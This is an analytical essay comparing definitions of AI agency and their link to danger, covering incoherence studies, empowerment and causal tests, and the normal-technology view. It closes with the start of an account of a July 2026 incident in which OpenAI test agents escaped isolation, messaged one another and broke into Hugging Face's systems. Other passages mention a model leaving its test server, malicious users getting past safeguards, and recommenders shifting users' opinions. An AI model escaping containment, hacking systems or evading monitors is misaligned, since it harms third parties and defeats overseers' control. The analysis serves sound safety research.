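More capable models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters), larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

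The results are less damaging to the goal-pursuit view than that conclusion suggests. Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes less erratic. For example, a small model with an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, would score 25 per cent. A larger model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance, would score 80 per cent, although its variance is lower.

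The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training did not meaningfully misrepresent what people wanted on them. They worry that if training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as other errors shrink. Much of the concern about long-range goals is about models with this kind of bias.

The measure also compares separate attempts, so a model that steadily pursued a different wrong goal to the end of each attempt would score as highly incoherent. Carlsmith's condition requires only that a system keep to its plan long enough to carry it out. If one run in 10,000 went wrong this way, a company with a million runs a day would have 100 such runs each day.

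Incoherent systems can also do serious harm. An agent that deletes a hospital's records at random does as much damage as one that deletes them on purpose, but the random one will not resist when staff disconnect it and restore a backup. Incoherence therefore offers some reassurance about loss of control, but much less about accidents.

Coherence may also increase as developers train agents for longer tasks. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that a system that switches to a new goal at every obstacle will not reliably reach its original one. An agent that can finish a week-long coding project must therefore have some ability to keep pursuing the same goal, and Carlsmith points out that developers are already trying to build such agents.

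Hägele and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by collecting 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. This method is much harder to use outside a test, since an agent cannot, for example, make the same payment 32 times and average the results. The researchers expect other forms of error correction to help as well. Larger reasoning budgets also slightly reduced incoherence in most of the models they tested.

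An agent that keeps steadily to its assigned task is not necessarily dangerous. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish some code. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help in principle, but there may be no time to do it. He thinks many useful tasks are too short for large-scale power-seeking to help, but that a task like helping a company grow over five years might be long enough.

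## The view that agency should be defined by a system's effects

The third view defines agency by a system's effects on the world. Part of its appeal is that an inspector can often see what a system does, but cannot easily tell how far ahead it plans. Some researchers grade a system by how much it changes, or could change, the world. Others ask whether it acts as it does because of the effects its actions will have. A flood can change a great deal, but it does not flow in order to cause those changes. A mouse that turns right to reach some cheese does act because of an effect, although that effect matters only to the mouse.

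### Grading systems by their impact

Chan and colleagues, who gave the example of the factory robots, decline to offer a yes-or-no definition of agency. They describe four characteristics, and hold that a system has more agency the more it shows of them, particularly in combination:

- *Underspecification*: how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to achieve it.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in between.
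- *Goal-directedness*: how far it behaves as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, picks out the relevant papers, reads them, follows up their bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system can do the same task given only the topic, so the researcher no longer decides which papers matter.

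Of the four characteristics Chan and colleagues list, only directness of impact is strictly about effects. They include the other three partly to counter the belief that developers fully control what their software does. A developer who specifies a goal and leaves the method open may not foresee the effects. Chan and colleagues also object to a British defence strategy that governs AI by its "effects rather than the nature of any particular technology", because the strategy places no special oversight on increasingly agentic systems. So they do not hold a purely effects-based view.

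The directness of a system's impact is also different from its size. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. If landlords approved every rent it recommended, its impact would be indirect but still very large. A robot vacuum cleaner acts directly, but its impact is small.

A scale with no threshold doesn't settle which systems belong on a list. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used the four characteristics to decide which products to document, but had to set their own cut-off. They left out systems without a "meaningfully higher degree of agency" than ChatGPT-4o, which excluded many customer-service products sold as agentic and left 67 systems. For the following edition, Staufer and colleagues drew on several frameworks, including this one, and set more concrete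 tests, such as requiring an agent to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. They also judged impact separately from agency, using signs such as the number of people searching for a product and the market value of its developer, so a highly agentic system could still be left out for having too little impact.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe four dimensions of agency, one of which, efficacy, centres on a system's effects. Efficacy depends on how much the system can control within its environment and how much that environment matters to human life and well-being. They combine the two factors in a matrix with levels from E.0, the lowest, to E.5, the highest.

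| Type of environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A constrained system makes small, local and temporary changes. An intermediate one makes substantial, lasting changes, and a comprehensive one comes close to full control of its environment. In a simulated environment, someone can usually undo the system's changes. In a mediated environment, the system influences the real world only through people, as a chatbot does when a user follows its advice. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly, and some of the results are irreversible.

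AlphaGo, whose effects stay within a simulated game, is at E.1. A Waymo self-driving car is at E.4. It can only drive, but it does so on real roads among other people, where a collision cannot be undone.

An important advantage of the matrix over the 1995 criteria is that it grades a deployed system rather than a kind of software. The same language model can have little efficacy in a chat window and much more once a developer connects it to tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the model's profile may vary hugely for this reason.

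This scale handles purely digital action badly. One of the paper's examples is a financial system that can make trades worth millions of dollars. The market is real, no person stands between the system and the trade, and the system touches no physical object, so none of the three environments fits. The paper places Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at E.3, describing it as acting mainly in a mediated environment but able to shape the world more directly through computer operations. Most language-model agents don't fit the three environments either.

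The matrix also gives strange results for simple machines. A household thermostat acts on a physical room without a person's help, and its effects are small and local. It therefore counts as a constrained system in a physical environment, which puts it at E.3, the same level as a language model that can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance and suggest adding the speed, scale and reversibility of a system's effects. Scale alone would probably separate the thermostat from the language model.

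### Measuring influence in bits

For the degree of impact, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a measure called *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Empowerment puts a number on a system's options:

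empowerment = max I(A; S).

Here A is the system's action and S is its later sensor reading. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, or how much an observer learns about the reading by knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the system could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what a system could do, whether or not it does it.

If a system's actions make no difference that it can detect, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable states, its empowerment is log₂ N bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains. A lamp switch gives its user 1 bit, and a robot that can go to any of eight rooms has 3 bits. Measuring empowerment doesn't require guessing the system's goals, which is an advantage when nobody knows them.

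Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat empowerment as a number from 0 to 1, calling a system constrained below 0.33 and comprehensive from 0.67 upwards. But empowerment measured in bits can exceed 1. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures it in bits and gives an upper limit of T × log₂ K for someone who acts T times and chooses from K actions each time. Dividing by that limit would produce a scale from 0 to 1, but not a sensible ranking. The lamp switch has 1 bit out of a possible 1, so it would score 1.0 and count as comprehensive. A trading program that can choose among 1,024 orders, but can reliably produce only 32 distinguishable results, has 5 bits out of a possible 10, so it would score 0.5 and count as intermediate.

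Even without the division, empowerment measures how many options a user has, but not how much they matter. A switch that launches a missile gives its user 1 bit of empowerment, the same as the lamp switch. The stakes have to be judged separately, and the three types of environment are only a rough guide to them.

Empowerment can still be useful for tracking how one agent's influence changes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a version based on the actions an agent actually takes. A program trained on records of the agent's runs tries to pick out what the agent later observed from a set of unrelated observations, once with the agent's action as input and once without it. The more the action helps, the greater the agent's estimated influence.

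One experiment removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094 (the estimate can fall slightly below zero). Nobody had told the program that logging in was important. A monitor built this way might detect an agent gaining access that the monitor's designers had not thought to list, but it could not determine whether the agent had permission. In this experiment, the assigned tasks required the login.

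The estimate sometimes gives surprisingly high scores. In a customer-service test, small models invented many invalid tool calls, and the variety of resulting error messages registered as influence. On tasks set in a copy of the Reddit website, a model called Qwen performed poorly but scored high because it left the test server for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs. Song and colleagues regard this as artificial inflation, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure skill at the task. For safety research, though, a measure of influence should detect when an agent leaves its test environment.

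They also acknowledge that the measure does not capture influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. This omission is more serious because a system that did all its damage by persuading people could look almost powerless.

### Whether a system acts because of its effects

Measures of impact do not distinguish an effect that a system pursues from one that just happens. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost.

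They derive a test from this. A system counts as an agent if it would change its policy, meaning the rule it uses to choose its actions, if those actions had different effects.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways: it arrives on the right and the cheese is there, or it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead. The probabilities are therefore:

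- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse should go right. An experimenter could then change where the cheese usually is, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse normally ends up on the wrong side.

| Cheese is on the right | Mouse reaches the square it chose | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
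| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A real mouse will switch sides when the best choice switches, if it has had time to learn about the change. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does just as well in the first row, so someone who watched only that case could not tell the two apart. Moving the cheese would reveal the difference, so the test needs an experiment, or at least a well-founded prediction of how one would turn out. The system must also be able to learn about the change, for instance over repeated rounds, because even a real mouse could go the wrong way the first time someone secretly moves the cheese.

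The same method can show what an agent wants. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing. If the mouse wanted only the cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer matters. If it keeps adjusting, it must want to be in a particular square for some other reason. This is in effect a test for instrumental goals. If an AI agent collects computing power, an experimenter could make extra computing power useless for the agent's task and check whether the agent still collects it.

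Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies a system's agents and their objectives under certain assumptions. Two of these are that every agent makes the best possible choice and that the experimenter can change each relevant part of the environment in a way the agents can learn about. But language models often choose badly, and nobody can change the economy around a trading agent to see how it responds. The test is much more practical in a software simulation, where experiments are easy to run, although the result then applies to the real world only as far as the simulation resembles it.

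### Thermostats, frozen policies and language models

Franklin and Graesser's definition includes a thermostat, but the causal test excludes it. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler without changing the thermostat. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on and makes the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt to the change, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent.

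If a thermostat's designers had known that the machine it controls would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to work the other way round. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* therefore does adapt, and this larger system is an agent under this definition.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Developers often freeze the policy after training. If the effects of its actions then change, a frozen policy generally behaves as before, so it is not an agent by this test. The training process does count as an agent, because training again in the changed environment would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

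One reader, commenting on the online summary of *Discovering Agents*, objected that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find it odd to count a system together with its creation process as an agent. Under this definition, a company that sells a frozen trading policy could truthfully say that its product is not an agent, even if the product loses customers' money. The agent would be the training process, which may never have handled that money.

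The question is harder for language models. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, just as they freeze a trading policy. But a model can respond to new information in its context, the text it is processing, without any change to those parameters.

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal test and treat agency as a matter of degree. They classify thermostats as having no adaptation and language models as adapting "contextually". MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking, which runs from creatures that adapt only by evolution, through those that learn from experience and those that plan, to those that learn from others. They think language models probably belong at the top, since people can teach them things in a prompt. Both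 papers classify models by how they work, without testing them.

A direct test would be easy to design. A tester could give an agent one command that archives files and another that deletes them, and ask it to free some disk space without losing anything. The tester would then swap what the commands do and change the manual to match. If the agent switches to the other command, its choice depends on what the commands do. A capable model would probably pass, but it might do worse if it had to discover the swap from the results of its own actions.

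Whether that counts as changing its policy depends on what "policy" means. A policy is better understood as what a system does in a given kind of situation once it has learned how that situation works. On this reading, a model that adapts within its context passes the causal test, because the earlier part of its context can play the same role as the earlier rounds that Kenton and colleagues' mouse learns from. On the strictest reading, a model's policy is the complete rule that turns everything it has read into its next output. The model then fails the test, because the swap changed the manual but not that rule. This reading is too strict, since a mouse that learned by fixed rules in its brain would fail for the same reason.

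It passes at least to some degree. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. An agent might cope immediately with a renamed command but fail to notice that its weekly report now goes to the public instead of to its manager.

### Burst dams and harmless mice

No one seriously proposes defining agency by impact alone, which would make a burst dam an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an entity without a goal is not an agent, whatever its impact, and Chan and colleagues include goal-directedness among their characteristics of agency. Empowerment also excludes the dam, because the water has no alternative actions, and an action that could not have been different carries no information.

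However, a definition based on empowerment would count a similar system as an agent. Suppose a dam's gates move at random among ten settings, each of which produces a different water level downstream. If a gauge reports the level back to the gates, they have log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of empowerment, and they could flood a town. But they have no goal and would keep moving in the same way if the river ran dry, so the causal test correctly excludes them.

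The causal test used alone has the opposite fault, since the mouse passes it. The mouse's choice determines where it ends up only three times in four, so it has only about 0.19 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit on a dry floor. Nothing it does in its three squares could harm anyone, so adapting to effects is not in itself a sign of danger.

Combining the two proposals sorts these cases better than either does alone.

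| | Small effects on people | Large effects on people |
|---|---|---|
| Does not adapt | Thermostat | Burst dam; faulty payroll program |
| Adapts | Mouse | Agent with five years to expand a company |

The combination helps most in choosing safeguards. Cutting the faulty payroll program's connection to the bank stops it, because it will not look for another account. A planner that has lost one way of paying a supplier may well find another, so anyone choosing safeguards for an adaptive system has to consider how the system will respond to them.

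However, requiring a system to both adapt and have large effects is too narrow a test for deciding what to inspect. It removes false positives such as the mouse but adds false negatives, because a regulator who used it would miss the payroll program and the frozen trading policy.

Defining agency by a system's effects works better when applied to one effect at a time. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system that recommends online content and earns a reward when people click. It might push users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues had suggested preventing this by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's original opinions. The system would then gain nothing by changing those opinions.

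Kenton and colleagues show that the remedy may fail, depending on how developers build the model of the user. If they train it on past clicks, it reflects how earlier recommendations shifted people's opinions. If people had reacted differently, the model's predictions would be different, and so would the recommendations. The system is then adapting to its own influence on opinions, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. The causal test can thus show whether the influence is more than a side effect, but a measure of impact is still needed to find out how far opinions move and whether that is a cause for concern.

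Testers could examine an off switch in the same way. Kenton and colleagues also consider an agent whose decisions a person can override, and find that its best policy generally depends on how the override works. Testers could vary whether the switch works, make sure the agent can learn about it, and see whether its behaviour changes. A change would show that the switch affects the agent's choices, which the testers could then investigate further. It would not prove resistance, since the agent might just be saving its work earlier when it expects to be stopped.

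MacDermott and colleagues, several of whom worked on *Discovering Agents*, now treat influence and adaptation as separate dimensions of agency, along with others such as coherence and self-preservation. They note that a satellite navigation system is somewhat goal-directed but does not try to preserve itself. A single score for agency would hide that difference.

Every version of this approach requires someone to decide which effects to examine and where the system ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether anything is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary, which causes one considers, what one accepts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour one counts as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a feature of the observer's perspective rather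 than an objective feature of the system.

The objection matters less for safety than for philosophy. An inspector can ask whether a system with a given set of tools would change its behaviour to keep control of a customer's money, without knowing whether it is an agent from every point of view. The answer to a question this precise does not depend on the observer. But people choose which question to ask, and their interests differ. The seller of the frozen trading policy would want the system's boundary drawn tightly around the product, while its customers would want the assessment to cover the training process as well. Whoever writes a legal definition will have to decide where that boundary lies.

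## The view that being an agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger

The fourth view holds that harm depends on what a system can do, what it has access to, and how well the people and institutions around it prevent and repair mistakes. Because this view doesn't sort systems by agency, it avoids the problem of where an agent's boundary lies. On this view, any definition of an agent will include some harmless systems and leave out some dangerous ones.

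### AI as a normal technology

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people controlled.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that discussions of "intelligence" conflate capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks, with power, which is its ability to modify its environment. The usual fear is that AI systems will gain more power as they become more capable, and that this will lead to loss of control. Many researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that it will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead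 keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

Most of their methods come from older branches of engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker halts operations when some measure passes a set limit. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices. Regulators afterwards introduced new circuit breakers, which they could do without deciding whether the trading programs were agents.

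In this account, institutions matter as much as access. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics accuse of testing on its customers, faces lawsuits. Any definition of agency would classify all four companies' cars in much the same way, so agency can't explain these differences. But four companies are too few to show that safety culture caused them, especially as their technology also differed.

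Narayanan and Kapoor make one concession to the view that long-range goal pursuit is the danger. They accept that training a system to maximise a single objective over a long period is more likely than other designs to produce unintended behaviour, but they expect such systems to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. They say a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them "as quickly as possible" would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

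### AI as a collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, reaches a similar position by arguing that AI developers produce services. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), he described AI systems as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. Agents are one class of product that provides services, and he sees no reason why progress in AI should depend on them.

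The report has a chapter on the risks of services, which include empowering bad actors and making applications more addictive.

In a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler explains why he does not expect capable systems to develop a drive to survive. Evolution selected whole organisms, and those that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Developers select parameters and designs that perform well on tasks, and this process does not normally reward a system for continuing to exist. He also points out that the argument about instrumental goals applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that a system can reason about such goals without acting on them.

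He allows for exceptions, since a model may imitate the ambitions of people in its training text, and reinforcement learning or commercial pressure may also produce self-preserving behaviour. But he thinks these result from particular choices, which developers can change. The failure that worries him most involves no rogue agent. Social media feeds hold people's attention, exactly as their designers selected them to do, and he blames the feeds for addiction and polarisation.

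For large projects, Drexler proposes dividing the work as an ordinary organisation does. Some models draft alternative plans, people choose among them, other models carry out pieces of the chosen plan, and still others assess the results. The models that act have limits on their authority and resources, but not on their capability.

Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that its model fitted the development of language models quite well. But companies have since started to sell agents that work for hours or days with little supervision. The demand for them is obvious, since someone who wants software to earn money unattended has little use for a set of bounded services that each wait for instructions. Drexler's account is therefore more convincing as an argument that capability and agency can be separated than as a forecast that they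 will be.

### Harmless systems that count as agents

A household thermostat senses the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and so changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accept that this makes it an agent, though they remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes of a definition. They put it at the low end of their scale because it has a single action and an "absurdly simple" control structure. Kenton and colleagues' causal test does not count the thermostat as an agent.

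Jennings and colleagues accept that a thermostat is autonomous, but they do not count it as an agent because it lacks flexibility, which they define as a combination of reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. They exclude the mail program xbiff for the same reason. Requiring flexibility removes a false positive, but their reasoning covers process control systems in general, and their example of a complex one is the control system of a nuclear reactor. The definition therefore excludes both a thermostat and software whose failure could contribute to a nuclear accident.

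Sumpy is a better example of a harmless agent because it resembles software people might want. It is a program from the 1990s that runs in a computer's file system. One part moves through the directories, another compresses files, a third makes backups, and a fourth puts the program to sleep when the computer is busy. Franklin and Graesser count Sumpy and each of its four parts as agents.

Sumpy does much the same job as Weld and Etzioni's softbot, but it only compresses and copies files, while the softbot could also delete them. Giving Sumpy a delete command would make it more dangerous without making it any more of an agent.

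Franklin and Graesser divide software agents into task-specific agents such as Sumpy, entertainment agents, and computer viruses. So at least one classic taxonomy included dangerous programs, although the underlying definition does not distinguish them from harmless ones. Franklin and Graesser note that "agent" commonly means either one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission, and they built their definition on the first meaning. A definition built on the second would have excluded viruses, since the owner of an infected computer gives no permission.

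### Dangerous systems that fail some of the criteria

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. The usual estimate is that it infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of those connected. The Morris worm ran so many copies of itself that computers became unusable, though it did not destroy files.

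On reaching a computer, the worm checked whether another copy was already running there. Morris realised that administrators could protect their machines with a decoy that always answered yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. This was far too often, which is why so many copies built up. The worm also ran under the name of an ordinary system program and kept changing its process number, which made it harder to find and stop.

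The worm was clearly autonomous, and it looked for new targets without waiting for events to prompt it. The case that it had social ability is weak, because its copies communicated only to check for one another's presence. It tried several ways of breaking in, but they came from a fixed list, so it is doubtful that it had the flexibility that Jennings and colleagues require.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, provides a clearer case. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing program lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. That function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had disconnected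 it from the part of the program that counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders. To fill 212 customer orders, the program sent millions of orders to the market and traded about 397 million shares.

The program took no initiative and pursued no plan. Its fault was that what it had already bought made no difference to what it did next, so it fails Franklin and Graesser's definition for the same reason the payroll program does. It was dangerous because it had direct access to the market and weak safeguards. Nobody checked the eighth server or acted on the automated emails that mentioned the error before trading opened, and no automatic limit stopped the program when its purchases grew far beyond what customers had ordered. Staff then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

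Other dangerous systems take no action and only supply information. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by Epic, a supplier of hospital software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. MYCIN, which Jennings and colleagues did not count as an agent because it only gave advice, was the same broad kind of medical software.

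A question-answering model can also help someone who intends harm. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, an attacker wants to trick a company's employee into revealing a password. The attacker asks a model to summarise public profiles and write a persuasive email, and neither request is malicious in itself. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and the model has no information about that. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) describes real misuse, citing Anthropic's September 2026 report that malicious users had repeatedly got past its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and mass surveillance, often successfully. Some of them may have used agents, so the report is not evidence about question-answering alone.

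The table shows how these cases score on the four weak criteria and the four risk-relevant properties. A question mark means the entry is open to dispute.

| System | Autonomy | Social ability | Reactivity | Pro-activeness | Goal persistence | Independent consequential action | Resource acquisition | Resistance to interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No? | No | No? | No | No |
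| Sumpy | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes? | No | No |
| Morris worm | Yes | No? | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
| Knight Capital's program | Yes | No? | No? | No | No? | Yes | No? | No |
| Sepsis predictor | Yes? | No | Yes? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Question-answering model with a malicious user | No | Yes? | No? | No | No | No | No | No |

Several of the disputes come from loose wording in the criteria. Knight's program sent and received messages from stock exchanges in a standard format, which a generous reader could call a communication language. It also acquired billions of dollars' worth of shares beyond what its task required, but the shares were a liability and the program had no means of using them. The worm's resource acquisition is disputable because its author intended it to spread, although the owners of the computers did not.

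Even with these doubts, the trading program meets fewer of the classic criteria than a thermostat does. Independent consequential action is a better guide to danger, since it picks out the worm and the trading program and excludes the thermostat. But it misses the two systems that only supply information, as do the other three risk-relevant properties. All four properties describe how people might lose control of a system, so they were unlikely to cover systems that are dangerous because people rely on them too much or use them to hurt someone.

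### What the counterexamples leave standing

These cases show that meeting the classic criteria is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger, but the criteria could still be correlated with danger. We can't infer how long heavy smokers live on average from one who lived to 95. Similarly, the six systems in the table were chosen because they are difficult cases for the definitions, so the share of agents among them isn't evidence of the share among dangerous systems in general.

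A defender of the criteria can also say that a first screen does not have to be accurate if a second test follows. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 programs from the start, 100 met the criteria, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Suppose a second test, based on what each program can reach, keeps 8 of those 9 and only 18 of the 91 harmless agents. Inspectors then examine 26 programs in detail instead of 1,000 and find 8 of the 10 dangerous ones.

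Franklin and Graesser would probably have approved of a second test, since they thought their class of agents was too large to be useful without further requirements for a particular purpose. But a second test can only remove false positives, because it isn't applied to dangerous programs that the first screen rejected. A regulator could reduce this problem by widening the first screen to include any system that can move money or operate machinery without approval, whether or not it is an agent. That would cover Knight's program and the reactor's control system, but it would still miss the model that helps to write fraudulent emails. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend placing defences against that threat elsewhere, such as in mail filters and staff training.

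The Morris worm suggests that agency can add to a system's danger beyond what an inspector would expect from its capability, its access and the safeguards around it. Morris could have used the same security holes by hand, but not on thousands of computers overnight. The program's autonomy and initiative made that scale possible, and a few known weaknesses became a national problem.

A deeper problem for the normal-technology view is that a system that can find passwords or break into other computers may obtain access that nobody granted. The view assumes that people grant access, which is correct for a trading program or a thermostat. Least privilege works against a more capable system only if the barriers hold, which depends partly on how persistently the system tests them. In these cases, access depends partly on agency, so the two are not separate factors.

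Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved some way towards this position. In a May 2026 essay on government intervention, they acknowledged that attackers, unlike companies, can cause harm with a new capability without a slow process of adoption, so safety from misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. They went further in September, after several companies' agents had escaped from tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also singled out cyberattacks as a risk with "unique properties that allow agents to carry it out autonomously".

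They still deny that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather defend against particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, than against agents as such. They also expect more benefit from extra spending on controls than on alignment, the effort to give systems the right aims. The admission about precautions matters more to their argument than they suggest. If danger depends on institutions, and the institutions closest to the most capable systems neglected known safeguards, then by their own theory those systems were more dangerous than the 2025 essay supposed.

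Some researchers who worry about loss of control now concentrate on a system's surroundings too, though for a more practical reason. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on external factors, such as a system's intended use and the environment it runs in, because the role of capabilities and propensities is still poorly understood. One can take this approach and still think those internal factors matter a great deal.

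### Measuring the correlation

To measure how strongly agency and danger are correlated, researchers would need a sample of systems that includes non-agents. Raters would score each system on the classic criteria without knowing whether it had caused harm. Researchers would also need to record how much people used each system and what it had access to.

A cheaper method, common in medicine, is a case-control study. Researchers would take systems that had caused serious incidents and compare them with similar systems that had not. Suppose 60 of 100 systems in the first group met the criteria, against 20 of 100 in the second. The odds ratio would be

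(60 ÷ 40) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 6.

Because serious incidents are rare, this would mean agents were about six times as likely as non-agents to cause one. The researchers could then choose a new comparison group with the same access to money, data and machinery as the first. If 50 of those 100 systems met the criteria, the odds ratio would fall to (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 1.5. Most of the apparent danger of agents would then come from the access people tend to give them, as the fourth view predicts. If the ratio stayed near 6, the result would count against that view.

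No public dataset appears to allow this comparison. Incident databases collect failures but don't count the similar systems that caused none. Staufer and colleagues' index leaves out non-agents, and Huang and colleagues compared language models only with one another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, ranging from no signs of trouble, to signs seen only in research, to isolated and then repeated incidents in real use. Using such a scale consistently would make incidents easier to compare, but it would not supply the missing comparison group.

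Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. If agents that hide their actions escape notice, incident records will understate the danger of agents. But companies may watch agents more closely than ordinary software and report more of their failures, which would make the records overstate it.

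## How the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 fits the criteria

A single incident can show which properties mattered in one case, though it can't supply that missing comparison group. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills exchanged messages without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident left an unusually full record, and investigators later read the agents' messages and much of their written reasoning.

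### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. From 7 July, OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of language-model agents, some with enough compute to work for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but some got past this isolation.

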